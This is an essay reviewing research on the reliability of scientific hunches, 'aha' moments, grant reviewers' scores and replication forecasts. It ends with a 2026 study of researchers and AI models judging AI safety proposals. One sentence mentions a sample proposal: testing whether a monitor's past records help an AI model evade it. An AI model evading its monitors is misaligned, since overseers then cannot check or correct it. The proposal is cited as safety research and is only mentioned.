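A hunch would be especially useful if it grew stronger as a researcher approached a solution. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked students to mark how "warm" they felt every 15 seconds while they worked on a problem. Some problems were school algebra, and others were insight problems, which are easy once a person sees the trick. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and students had to say when the lake was half covered (day 59). Warmth rose gradually during the last minute before a correct answer on algebra problems, but on insight problems it hardly rose until students found the answer.

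The students had also ranked the problems beforehand by how likely they thought they were to solve them. The rankings predicted success moderately well for algebra, with a correlation of 0.40, but the correlation for insight problems was only 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Students were overconfident about both kinds. They solved 34% of the insight problems after expecting to solve 59%, and 55% of the algebra problems after expecting to solve 73%.

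The group's success rate on a problem was a much better predictor of whether a particular student would solve it than the student's own expectation, with correlations of 0.77 for insight problems and 0.60 for algebra. A researcher judging whether a problem is within reach may therefore learn more from how others have done on similar problems than from her own sense of promise.

In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, people's ratings of warmth, or how close they felt to a solution, rose more steadily before wrong answers than before right ones. On 78% of the problems they solved, the ratings rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before the solution came.

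These results seem to conflict with those on word triads, where people did sense an answer they had not found. Zander and colleagues describe this as a disagreement between two research traditions. Researchers on intuition think that a hunch builds up gradually into an insight. Researchers on insight think that a person often has to give up her first idea of the problem before she can find the answer. Both may be right about the puzzles they study. The solution to a triad is a word that people already associate with the other three, so their memories can lead them to it. The lily problem reminds people of halving, which leads them to the wrong answer, day 30.

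Some research problems need a known method that the researcher hasn't yet thought to try, and experience should give her useful hunches about those. Others need a new way of seeing the problem, and her sense of progress on those may be worthless. She often can't know which kind of problem she has until she has solved it.

### Are sudden answers more accurate?

Psychologists call it an "aha" experience when an answer arrives suddenly, with pleasure and a sense of certainty. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) tested whether this certainty is justified. Otto describes their four experiments for Drexel University in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*. People had about 15 seconds to answer each puzzle, and then reported whether the answer had come as an insight or they had worked it out.

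*Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving* (Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson, 2022) collected results from this and similar studies and added new results on matchstick arithmetic, in which a person moves one match to correct a false equation. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* compared the two kinds of answer in more than 400 people.

| Puzzle | Study | Correct with an "aha" | Correct without one |
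|---|---|---|---|
| Word triads | Salvi and colleagues | 94% | 78% |
| Anagrams | Salvi and colleagues | 98% | 92% |
| Rebus puzzles | Salvi and colleagues | 79% | 63% |
| Scrambled images | Salvi and colleagues | 78% | 42% |
| Word triads | *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond, a related puzzle | *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | 38% | 19% |
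| Matchsticks, no hint | Strickland and colleagues | 76% | 59% |

The matchstick difference was not statistically significant, but only 46 people took that version of the test. Otherwise the pattern is consistent. Within a given kind of puzzle, a person's answers are more likely to be right when they come with an "aha", but these answers can still be mostly wrong, as they were in TriBond.

Salvi and colleagues think insights are right more often because they reach consciousness only when the unconscious work is complete, while a person reasoning step by step can stop early and guess. Their timing data fit this explanation. On the word puzzles, 34% of the answers people gave in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier answers, and most of the late errors came from analysis. But the experiments compared insight with reasoning under a 15-second deadline, so a researcher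 who has a week to work out an answer and check it may be no less accurate than one who has a flash of insight.

Wrong answers can bring an "aha" too. *What about False Insights?* found that these false insights feel weaker on average, with less pleasure and certainty, but only by degree. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* produced them deliberately. People first saw words on a theme and then tried to unscramble letters that resembled, but did not spell, another word on that theme. Most of their "aha" moments on these anagrams were false. A researcher who has read about one mechanism for a month may be similarly primed when she looks at ambiguous data.

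### When the feeling belongs to something else

Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) propose that people use the feeling of insight as a quick substitute for reviewing the evidence. If so, an "aha" about one thing might make them believe another. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) showed people unprovable claims with the last word scrambled, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl". People tried to unscramble the word (*illusion*), rated the truth of the whole claim from 1 to 12, and then reported whether they had experienced an "aha" moment.

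People rated claims 7.2 on average when they had an "aha" moment and 6.4 when they did not. A second sample produced almost the same difference, and it remained when the researchers counted only solved anagrams. But the researchers could not choose who had an "aha" on which claim. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may solve the anagram in that claim more easily and enjoy solving it more, so the belief could have caused the feeling.

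A follow-up experiment randomly assigned people to conditions. The group that did the task as before gave an average rating of 6.9. Another group solved the anagram and saw the claim ten seconds later. They averaged 6.0, as did people who rated each claim before solving any anagram. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the feeling must coincide with the claim to affect belief. That is plausible, but the delayed group also solved the anagram without the sentence around it, and completing a claim yourself might make it more convincing even without an "aha".

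Researchers often solve a small problem while working on a big one. Someone who finally gets a difficult piece of analysis code to run may feel, for at least a few seconds, that the theory behind the analysis is right.

In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) studied the "aha" feeling outside the laboratory by reanalysing the diaries of 45 physicists and 53 professional writers. The participants had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks and rated its creativity from 1 to 7, then rated the same ideas again six months later. The writers at first rated their "aha" ideas 1.1 points above their other ideas, but the gap later shrank to 0.3. The physicists' gap shrank less, from 0.8 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that this is because physicists' problems more often have one right answer that they can check.

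The physicists' result is encouraging for scientific hunches, but they judged their own ideas both times and may have stayed fond of them. A second study avoided this problem by giving the same 100 people word triads, which have one answer, and asking them for unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box, which independent judges rated for creativity. On average, the correlation between the strength of a person's insight and the quality of the answer was 0.59 for the triads and 0.16 for the unusual uses. Choosing a research question is probably more like thinking of unusual uses than solving triads.

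### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied its successes, so they expected to disagree when they wrote their 2009 paper together. But they agreed that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice with those cues, with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise appears only under conditions researchers can specify.

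An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but she can still use the cues to recognise favourable bets. By contrast, a share's price would already reflect any reliable public cue to its future price, so Kahneman and Klein would not trust a trader's hunch, however experienced the trader.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them himself and his hunches kept coming true.

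People also can't rely on how sure they feel. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost useless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that no feeling distinguishes a correct intuition from a faulty one. The "aha" experiments suggest that this is slightly too strong for puzzles with one answer, where right answers do tend to feel better. Their conclusion roughly fits the evidence on open-ended judgements.

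The same person can meet the two conditions in one task and fail them in another. Auditors can be expert with figures such as unpaid bills and much worse with signs of fraud. An early list of professions with real expertise includes physicists and mathematicians, but not all their judgements are necessarily expert. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic studies. The methodologists followed their intuitions and chose badly, although they knew the rules for finding the right answer.

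### Three research decisions

**Debugging an experiment** comes closest to meeting both conditions. The same mistake in the code tends to produce the same odd shape in a graph, a researcher sees hundreds of such mistakes, and she finds out within hours whether a fix has worked. If she has a hunch about the cause, she should usually check it first, since checking takes little time. But her experience will be one-sided, because she investigates bugs that ruin her results and may never notice a bug that improves them, such as test questions leaking into the training data. Her sense that a good result is sound will therefore be less reliable than her sense that something is broken.

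**Choosing a year's project** meets the conditions only in part. Some cues are regular, such as whether good data exist and whether a first result is possible within a month. But a researcher may start only 30 or 40 such projects in her life, and it is often unclear whether a failure came from the idea, the execution or bad luck. The feedback can also mislead her, as it did the typhoid doctor, because she works harder on her favourite projects and so helps her hunches about them come true.

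A researcher can add to her experience by predicting how other people's projects will go and checking later. Kahneman and Klein note that fire commanders learn from fires they have only imagined or talked about. They also recommend a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and spends two minutes writing down why.

A simple scoring rule might also help. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared formulas with expert judgement. The formulas did better in about half the studies, and the experts did better in only eight. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days. But building a formula takes many similar cases and a reliable measure of success, and research seldom provides either. A researcher could at least score every proposal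 on the same few questions before consulting her hunch.

**Choosing a career-long programme** fails the second condition almost completely. A person makes the choice once or twice and learns the outcome decades later, too late to use the lesson. The first condition is doubtful too. Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, which Kahneman and Klein attributed to the complexity of history. Science may be more predictable than politics, since the laws of nature stay fixed, but the value of a programme also depends on instruments nobody has built yet and on what rival groups do.

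A hunch about a research programme must therefore draw mostly on other experience, such as the history of the field or success with smaller projects. That experience may be relevant, but nobody has had enough practice judging programmes to know how relevant it is. A researcher who is good at debugging may feel as sure about her programme as she does about the cause of a bug, and she cannot tell from the feeling that only her judgement about the bug is backed by years of feedback.

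## What do scientists say about their hunches and persistence?

Scientists who have made discoveries often credit hunches, a sense of beauty or a stubborn belief in an idea. They describe choices that laboratory puzzles don't test, such as which field to enter and whether to continue after ten years without success. But most of these accounts come from people whose choices turned out well, usually after they knew the outcome.

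### Surveys and interviews

In 1931 the chemists Washington Platt and R. A. Baker published a survey of scientists' hunches. They sent 1,450 questionnaires and received 232 replies, as Hodson reported in *What Is the Hunch?* (1935). Of the scientists who replied, 33% said they had hunches frequently, 50% occasionally and 17% never. More than half said they tried to encourage hunches, most often by putting the problem aside and doing other work.

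Only 16% of the 1,450 scientists surveyed answered Platt and Baker's questionnaire about hunches, and scientists who have hunches had more reason to answer. The replies therefore show that about 193 scientists, or 13% of those surveyed, had hunches, but not whether the scientists who didn't answer had them. Platt and Baker asked about sudden solutions to problems, so the survey is weak evidence about how scientists choose problems. According to Baker, a scientist needs a strong interest in the problem and a desire to solve it before a hunch will come. That desire could keep someone working on a problem without helping her judge the solutions that occur to her.

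Only 7% said their hunches were always correct. The others put their success rate between 10% and 90%. These figures are guesses from memory, and people probably forget their failed hunches sooner than their successful ones.

In the chapter on insight at Emotional Competency, a scientist gives an unusually detailed account of a failure. He had an exhilarating idea about his wife's puzzling research results. She pointed out that it contradicted conventional theory, but he remained sure of it and used it to predict the results of two new experiments. Only one prediction was right, and the couple gave up most of the idea. About a month later his wife suggested a simpler explanation, and he immediately felt sure of that one.

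Marton, Fensham and Chaiklin analysed broadcasts by Nobel laureates from 1970 to 1986. According to Brock (2015), in *Intuition and Insight: two concepts that illuminate the tacit in science education*, they found that 77% of the laureates either said they believed in scientific intuition or took it for granted when discussing it. This doesn't show that the laureates relied on intuition, or that intuition is reliable. Brock also warns that scientists use the word "intuition" to mean different things.

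For *Understanding “expert” scientists*, Dörfler and Eden (2019) interviewed 17 Nobel laureates and two winners of a leading prize in computer architecture, and all of them described using some form of intuition. The physicist Yoichiro Nambu spoke of "a kind of feeling" that something was interesting or promising. James Cronin, another physicist, described a sense of what will work that builds up over years of experience. Nambu was describing a feeling, but Cronin could equally have been describing recognition from memory.

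Douglas Osheroff chose his field, ultra-low-temperature physics, because he "just felt" that the technology would lead to something new. It did, and he shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that a rare form of helium becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction. Dörfler and Eden did not interview physicists who had the same feeling about a field that produced nothing new.

The unanimous result is also partly due to a broad definition of intuition. Dörfler and Eden counted phrases such as "just knowing" even when a laureate avoided the word itself. In *Research on intuition using intuition* (2014), they quote the economist Kenneth Arrow on advising students. Arrow could tell that an idea would fail either because somebody had already done it or because he could "just see" that it wouldn't work. He gives both reasons in the same sentence, though the first is knowledge of the literature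 rather than a hunch. Eden acknowledges in *What Can Extraordinary Researchers Tell Us About Doing Good Research?* (2019) that they could not check whether the laureates' stated views matched their practice.

Scientists seem less comfortable with the word "emotion". *Scientific Experiments beyond Surprise and Beauty* cites interviews that Stuart published in 2019, in which more senior scientists could name more roles for emotion in their work than less senior ones could. Experience may have taught them to use their feelings, or they may just be freer to admit having them.

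### Did the feelings come before the discovery?

The philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) makes a stronger claim than most of the scientists do. In *The passionate scientist*, he argues that emotions are essential to scientific thinking and contribute to justifying hypotheses as well as discovering them. His main example is *The Double Helix*, James Watson's 1968 memoir about finding the structure of DNA. *Epistemic emotions and intellectual virtues* reports that the most common emotion words Thagard found in the book concerned interest and the joy of discovery, followed by fear, hope, anger, distress, appreciation of beauty and surprise.

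The count of emotion words records how Watson wrote about the work 15 years later, when he had a Nobel Prize, so it can't separate what he felt in the laboratory from what he felt while writing in the 1960s. *Updating sentiment analysis of scientific narratives using AI emotions* used a language model to classify the emotion in each sentence of the memoir. Joy was the dominant emotion overall, and it was highest in the preface and epilogue, at nearly 70% of the total. The article attributes this to Watson's joy in retrospect.

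Watson's memoir is more informative about one of his mistakes. In February 1953 he thought he had worked out how the chemical units called bases pair in DNA, with each base joined to another of its own kind. He lay awake happily for hours, and only briefly feared that such a good idea could be wrong. By noon the next day, his colleague Jerry Donohue had told him he was using the wrong chemical forms of some of the bases. About a week later Watson found the correct pairs, and he and Francis Crick told each other that such a pretty structure had to exist.

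Watson was delighted by both structures, so he could not tell from his delight which was right and needed Donohue's chemistry. A defender of Thagard could reply that Watson's delight in the first structure faded once he had better information, as it should if the feeling reflects how well an idea fits the known facts. On that view, the feeling is a summary of the evidence a scientist already has and can be no more reliable than that evidence.

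In *Eureka Moments Shared by Chemists*, Seeman and Wu (2024) asked 18 chemists to recall a discovery that had brought them joy or enchantment, and sorted the stories into problems solved by a series of logical steps, memories of something already learned, and sudden insights. Because they asked only for joyful discoveries, they could not learn how often chemists make discoveries without joy, or feel joy about an idea that turns out to be wrong.

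In some of the stories, the joy came after the result. Bil Clemons was ecstatic when the first usable map of a protein channel appeared on his screen, after he had spent two years trying to determine its structure. Susan Kauzlarich was ecstatic once she had shown that her idea for a new material worked. Their joy came too late to have guided their choice of experiment, though the prospect of it may have kept them going.

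In about 1998, Joe Francisco noticed that models of atmospheric chemistry left out water, and his idea for including it opened up a new field. He recalled feeling "no immediate emotion, just the curiosity to explore". Whether he is a counterexample to Thagard depends on whether curiosity counts as an emotion. If it does, the claim that science needs emotion is much easier to accept, but also much less surprising.

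### Beauty and intellectual passion

In a 1908 essay, *L'Invention Mathématique*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that a sense of beauty helps mathematicians select ideas. He thought that conscious work on a problem starts the unconscious mind combining ideas, and that this continues after the mathematician has turned to something else. Nearly all the combinations are useless, and only those that appeal to her sense of mathematical beauty reach consciousness, where she can check them. Poincaré thought beauty was a good guide because an elegant combination lets the mind grasp a whole and its details together, and so may reveal a mathematical law.

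Henri Poincaré's best-known example of sudden insight comes from his own work on what he called Fuchsian functions. He first spent 15 days trying to prove that no such functions could exist. Later, after he had begun studying them, he went on a geological excursion and stopped thinking about mathematics. As he stepped onto a bus, he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, and verified the result when he got home.

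Poincaré thought that mathematicians' feelings determine which ideas they notice, but that they need proof to establish which are true. He admitted that sudden ideas sometimes failed, and observed that the failures would nearly always have been elegant if they had been true. On his account, then, the fact that an idea comes to mind is evidence that it is beautiful, and only indirectly that it is right. The account is very hard to test, because if mathematicians never become aware of the combinations of ideas they unconsciously reject, they cannot find out how many good ones they have lost.

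Poincaré thought that few people had this sense of beauty. *The Mathematical Unconscious* (Papert, 1978) describes this view as deeply embedded in our culture. If Poincaré was right, training could do little for a mathematician who lacked this sense.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was more concerned with what is worth knowing. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argued that there are endless facts and that no explicit rule can pick out the ones that deserve a scientist's time. In his view, scientists choose using "intellectual passions", which make some facts seem interesting and important. These passions also drive scientists to go beyond the existing evidence towards a discovery, and then to persuade others of it. Polanyi thought science could not do without them, so he held a version of the necessity reading.

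Polanyi thought such feelings could be wrong. One of his examples is the chemist Theodore Richards, who won a Nobel Prize for measuring atomic weights very precisely. Chemists later learned that many elements are mixtures of atoms with different weights. Frederick Soddy, who had helped to establish this, compared measurements like Richards's to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty. Polanyi used the case to argue that precision has little value unless the quantity matters to the rest of science. The case also shows that a whole field can consider something important that later seems much less so.

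A mechanism without feelings could replace feeling more easily in Poincaré's account than in Polanyi's. Poincaré's filter only has to rank combinations of ideas, which such a mechanism might be able to do. The passions Polanyi describes help determine what counts as valuable, so a replacement would need another source for its standard of value.

### Karikó, Blondlot and Millikan

The biochemist Katalin Karikó is a famous example of a scientist whose conviction proved right. Around 1990, at the University of Pennsylvania, she began trying to turn messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, into a medicine. She repeatedly failed to win grants, and in 1995 the university demoted her. A major obstacle was that laboratory-made RNA caused inflammation. In 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman reported that they could largely prevent this by replacing one of the RNA's building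 blocks with a slightly modified one. BioNTech and Moderna later used modified RNA in their Covid-19 vaccines, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

Karikó's conviction kept her working when grant reviewers saw little promise in the idea. But she could also give reasons for it. In an early experiment, she had put messenger RNA into cells and they had made the intended protein. Her story is good evidence that conviction can keep a scientist working on a correct idea for a long time, but weaker evidence that she could tell from a feeling that the idea was correct. In 1995 her colleagues had no obvious way to tell her conviction from that of someone who would fail.

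René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, was just as persistent about something that did not exist. In 1903 he announced a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected them by watching for a small spark or a faintly glowing surface to brighten slightly. Dozens of scientists soon reported seeing the effect, but others could not reproduce it.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot's group was using an aluminium prism to spread N-rays into a spectrum, and Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark. The observer kept reporting the same spectrum. Most physicists lost interest after Wood published his account, but Blondlot never withdrew his claim. His conviction kept him at a bad project, and it could also affect the data he used to test his claim, because he had to judge tiny changes in brightness by eye.

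Robert Millikan doubted the theory that he ended up supporting. In 1905 Albert Einstein had proposed that light delivers energy in packets, each equal to the light's frequency ν multiplied by Planck's constant h. When a packet knocks an electron out of a metal, the fastest electrons should leave with the packet's energy minus a fixed amount W, the energy needed to escape. An experimenter can measure their energy by finding the voltage V that just stops them. If e is the charge on an electron, Einstein's theory predicts that

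eV = hν − W.

A graph of V against ν should therefore be a straight line with slope h/e, whatever the metal. Millikan worked on the problem for about ten years and expected the equation to fail. Dirt on the metal could spoil the measurement, so he built an apparatus that shaved the surface clean inside a vacuum. In 1916 he reported that the graph was a straight line and used its slope to calculate an accurate value of h. In the same paper he accepted the equation but still rejected Einstein's explanation, calling his idea about light "reckless".

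Millikan did some of the best work of his career without believing the theory he was testing. He may still have been convinced that the question was important enough to work on for ten years. His doubts make the result more persuasive, because he was unlikely to have fooled himself into seeing a straight line he did not expect.

Millikan later remembered his view differently, writing in his 1950 autobiography that his results had left scarcely any interpretation open except Einstein's. The historian Gerald Holton has pointed out that this fits the 1916 paper poorly. If a careful experimenter can misremember whether he believed the theory, other scientists' recollections of their early hunches deserve some suspicion too.

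### What the success stories leave out

The mathematician Jacques Hadamard noticed that a questionnaire about how mathematicians work asked how they had succeeded but not why they had failed, which he thought was at least as important. Nearly all the testimony about conviction also leaves out failures.

Suppose that 1,000 researchers each feel strong conviction about an unlikely idea, and that 5% of them are right. Journalists and historians write about the 50 who succeed, but few people ask the other 950 about their conviction. Someone who read only the success stories would find conviction in all of them and wouldn't learn that it was usually wrong.

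A 5% success rate doesn't show that conviction is worthless, because researchers who lack conviction may succeed even less often with similar ideas. Suppose another 1,000 researchers pursue such ideas without conviction. If 50 of them succeed, conviction carries no information. If only ten succeed, the convinced researchers are five times as likely to be right, so conviction is informative even though it is wrong 95% of the time. If 100 succeed, conviction is a bad sign. We can't tell from the 50 famous stories which case is true, because they would be the same in all three.

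Even a fivefold difference in success would not prove that convinced researchers choose better ideas. They may succeed more often because they continue after setbacks that make other people stop. That would be a benefit, but a researcher with no strong feelings could get much of it by committing in advance to five years' work.

A test to separate choosing good projects from working longer on them would have researchers rate their conviction about each project in advance, then give every project the same time and money. It should compare strong and weak convictions held by the same person, since some people are confident about everything.

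Self-reports can still refute sweeping claims. If 17% of the scientists who answered Platt and Baker really never had hunches, hunches in Platt and Baker's sense are not essential to a scientific career. The Emotional Competency chapter suggests that these scientists had insights like everyone else and simply disliked the word "hunch". That may be right, but the 83% who said yes may also have had different things in mind.

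Scientists' reports of their own failures are especially valuable, because they have little reason to invent them. Watson's sleepless night is enough to show that an excellent scientist can feel delighted and almost certain about a wrong idea. Self-reports are much weaker evidence of why a scientist made a choice, since she can be sincerely wrong about her reasons.

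## Do researchers' confident judgements of an idea hold up?

Grant reviewers score an idea before anyone knows how it will turn out, so studies of their scores avoid the main weakness of scientists' stories. Several reviewers score the same proposal, so researchers can measure how much the reviewers agree and, years later, whether the projects with better scores produced more. Funders rarely ask reviewers how sure they are, so these studies test expert judgement in general. A 2026 experiment on AI safety proposals also recorded the judges' confidence.

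### How well do grant reviewers agree?

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), about three scientists review each proposal in detail and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 proposals. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on the research in it. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed from one another in how they turned the number of weaknesses they found into a score.

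Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, estimated the reliability of scores from a larger experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals and each proposal had about 26 reviews. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. The average of three reviewers' overall scores had a reliability of 0.2.

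Adding reviewers raises reliability because their individual quirks partly cancel. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A reliability of 0.2 for three reviewers implies about 0.08 for one and 0.5 for 12. Even with 12 reviewers, only half of the variation in average scores would reflect differences between the proposals.

Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count publications and past grants. They agreed much less about the significance of the research, the criterion closest to what researchers call taste. An agency would need 17 to 21 reviewers to judge significance with a reliability of 0.5.

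These low figures are partly due to the choice of proposals. Forscher and colleagues used only proposals that the NIH eventually funded, some of them after revision, and people find it harder to rank good proposals than to separate good from bad. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several other estimates come from similarly narrow ranges of proposals. It also describes an analysis of the full range of applications, which found a reliability of about 0.6 for several reviewers together.

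The newest data come from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several earlier estimates of about 0.2 for a single reviewer, but also one of 0.80.

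Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, though they had expected specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice more issues on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Most of the disagreement was about particular applications. It did not come from a few harsh or generous reviewers, since stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

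Reviewers seem to recognise weak proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top ones. Part of this gap arises because scores from 2.0 to 5.0 all counted as unfundable, so two reviewers could differ by two points on a weak application and still agree to reject it.

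### Does discussion help?

In *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues gave 25 cancer research proposals to four panels, with 42 reviewers in total. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final scores, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

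For example, two panels gave one proposal the same average score, 3.0, before discussing it. In one panel, the three main reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then said that they had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to 5. The other panel's reviewers finished at 3.0.

Each panel had settled on its own idea of what a score meant. Only 12 proposals were discussed by two or more panels, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is a reason to be careful about trusting agreement within a group. A researcher who becomes sure of her project in a lab meeting may have learned something about the project, or only what her lab likes. Hesselberg and colleagues also warn that people may agree after a discussion because they defer to authority or want to fit in.

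### Do better scores predict better research?

Reviewers' average score might still pick out the best projects even if individual reviewers disagree. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 suggested that it did. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the funded work. The relationship remained after the analysts controlled for each applicant's publications, previous grants and institution, so the reviewers weren't only rewarding good CVs.

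Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Among these grants, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time. Grants in the top 2% did better on average, but 17% of grants with the best possible score produced no citations.

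The two analyses are compatible, because with a hundred thousand grants, analysts can detect an average difference too small to be much help in choosing between two good proposals. Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't show how the rejected projects would have done. Citations are also an imperfect measure of good research. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that prestige may explain some of the success of the top 2%, because well-known scientists can attract both good scores and citations.

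Reviewers can probably recognise weak proposals and perhaps a few outstanding ones. Between those extremes, a reviewer's strong preference for one good proposal over another deserves little weight unless that reviewer has evidence the other reviewers lack.

### Can researchers tell which findings will replicate?

Forecasts of replications have a clearer right answer. A team repeats a published experiment, usually with more participants, and sees whether the effect appears again. In several large projects in psychology and the social sciences, researchers predicted the results by answering surveys and trading in prediction markets. A share in these markets pays out only if the finding replicates, so its price works as the group's estimate of the probability that it will.

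Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled four of these projects in *Predicting replicability* (2021). Roughly half of the 103 findings replicated, and the market predictions were correct 73% of the time. The average survey answers correlated with the results almost as closely as the market prices did (0.56 compared with 0.58).

So researchers as a group can tell, to some extent, which results to trust. But this is easier than choosing a project, because the forecasters could read a finished paper, in which weak statistical evidence was a warning sign. The figures also describe groups, in which individual errors partly cancel, so they don't show how far to trust one researcher who feels certain that a result is wrong.

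### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do. They first needed human judgements good enough to test the models against.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Several rounds of filtering left 45 questions with three AI-written proposals each, or 135 proposals in all. One proposal was to test whether seeing records of a monitoring system's past behavior helps an AI model that is trying to evade it.

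Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them judged the three proposals for each question. Each researcher first rated the proposals alone, from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual rating and four for discussion.

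Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, because two people who have just talked may agree only with each other, as members of each NIH panel did. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. The table shows the results for proposals that answered the same question, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
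|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Before discussion, strongly confident judgements matched other researchers' preferences only slightly more often than weakly confident ones did (59% versus 56% of the time). Discussion did not improve agreement overall, but afterwards the strongly confident judgements matched clearly more often than the weakly confident ones. Talking to a colleague may have helped researchers learn which of their opinions deserved confidence.

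The evidence for this is thin. Strongly confident judgements included about 45 agreements before discussion and 44 after it, while disagreements fell by about ten. A change that small could easily be chance. One researcher also made about half of the strongly confident judgements after discussion. That researcher agreed with others 62% of the time, compared with 59% for all the judgements they had made alone.

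Baig and colleagues also tried averaging the two partners' original scores without any discussion. Agreement was 57%, no better than before, which suggests that the conversations added something. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, used recordings of the conversations to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct such mistakes, which may be how the conversations helped. Other disagreements were harder to resolve. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

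### Where the 77% comes from

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, and most pairs compared proposals written for different questions.

Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and compared the scores. These supported the first researcher's preference 77% of the time, across the 85 pairs they could check. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, they report 83% agreement.

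The 77% therefore applies to cases where someone saw a large difference and felt sure of it. It also depends on a few proposals that appear repeatedly. Without the four most common, 52 pairs remain and human agreement falls to about 70%.

Agreement would probably also be lower elsewhere because Baig and colleagues tested their filters on the same judgements that they used to build the benchmark. They collected judgements on 24 more questions from four of the ten researchers, but left these out because agreement was much lower, which they took as a sign of poorer data. They may be right, since they had generated those proposals slightly differently, but the lower figure could also be closer to what is normal when researchers judge proposals.

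### Did the models do worse than people?

The team tested 19 AI models, all released by July 2026. The models scored between 41% and 60%, and Fable 5 did best. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking is unreliable and Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance.

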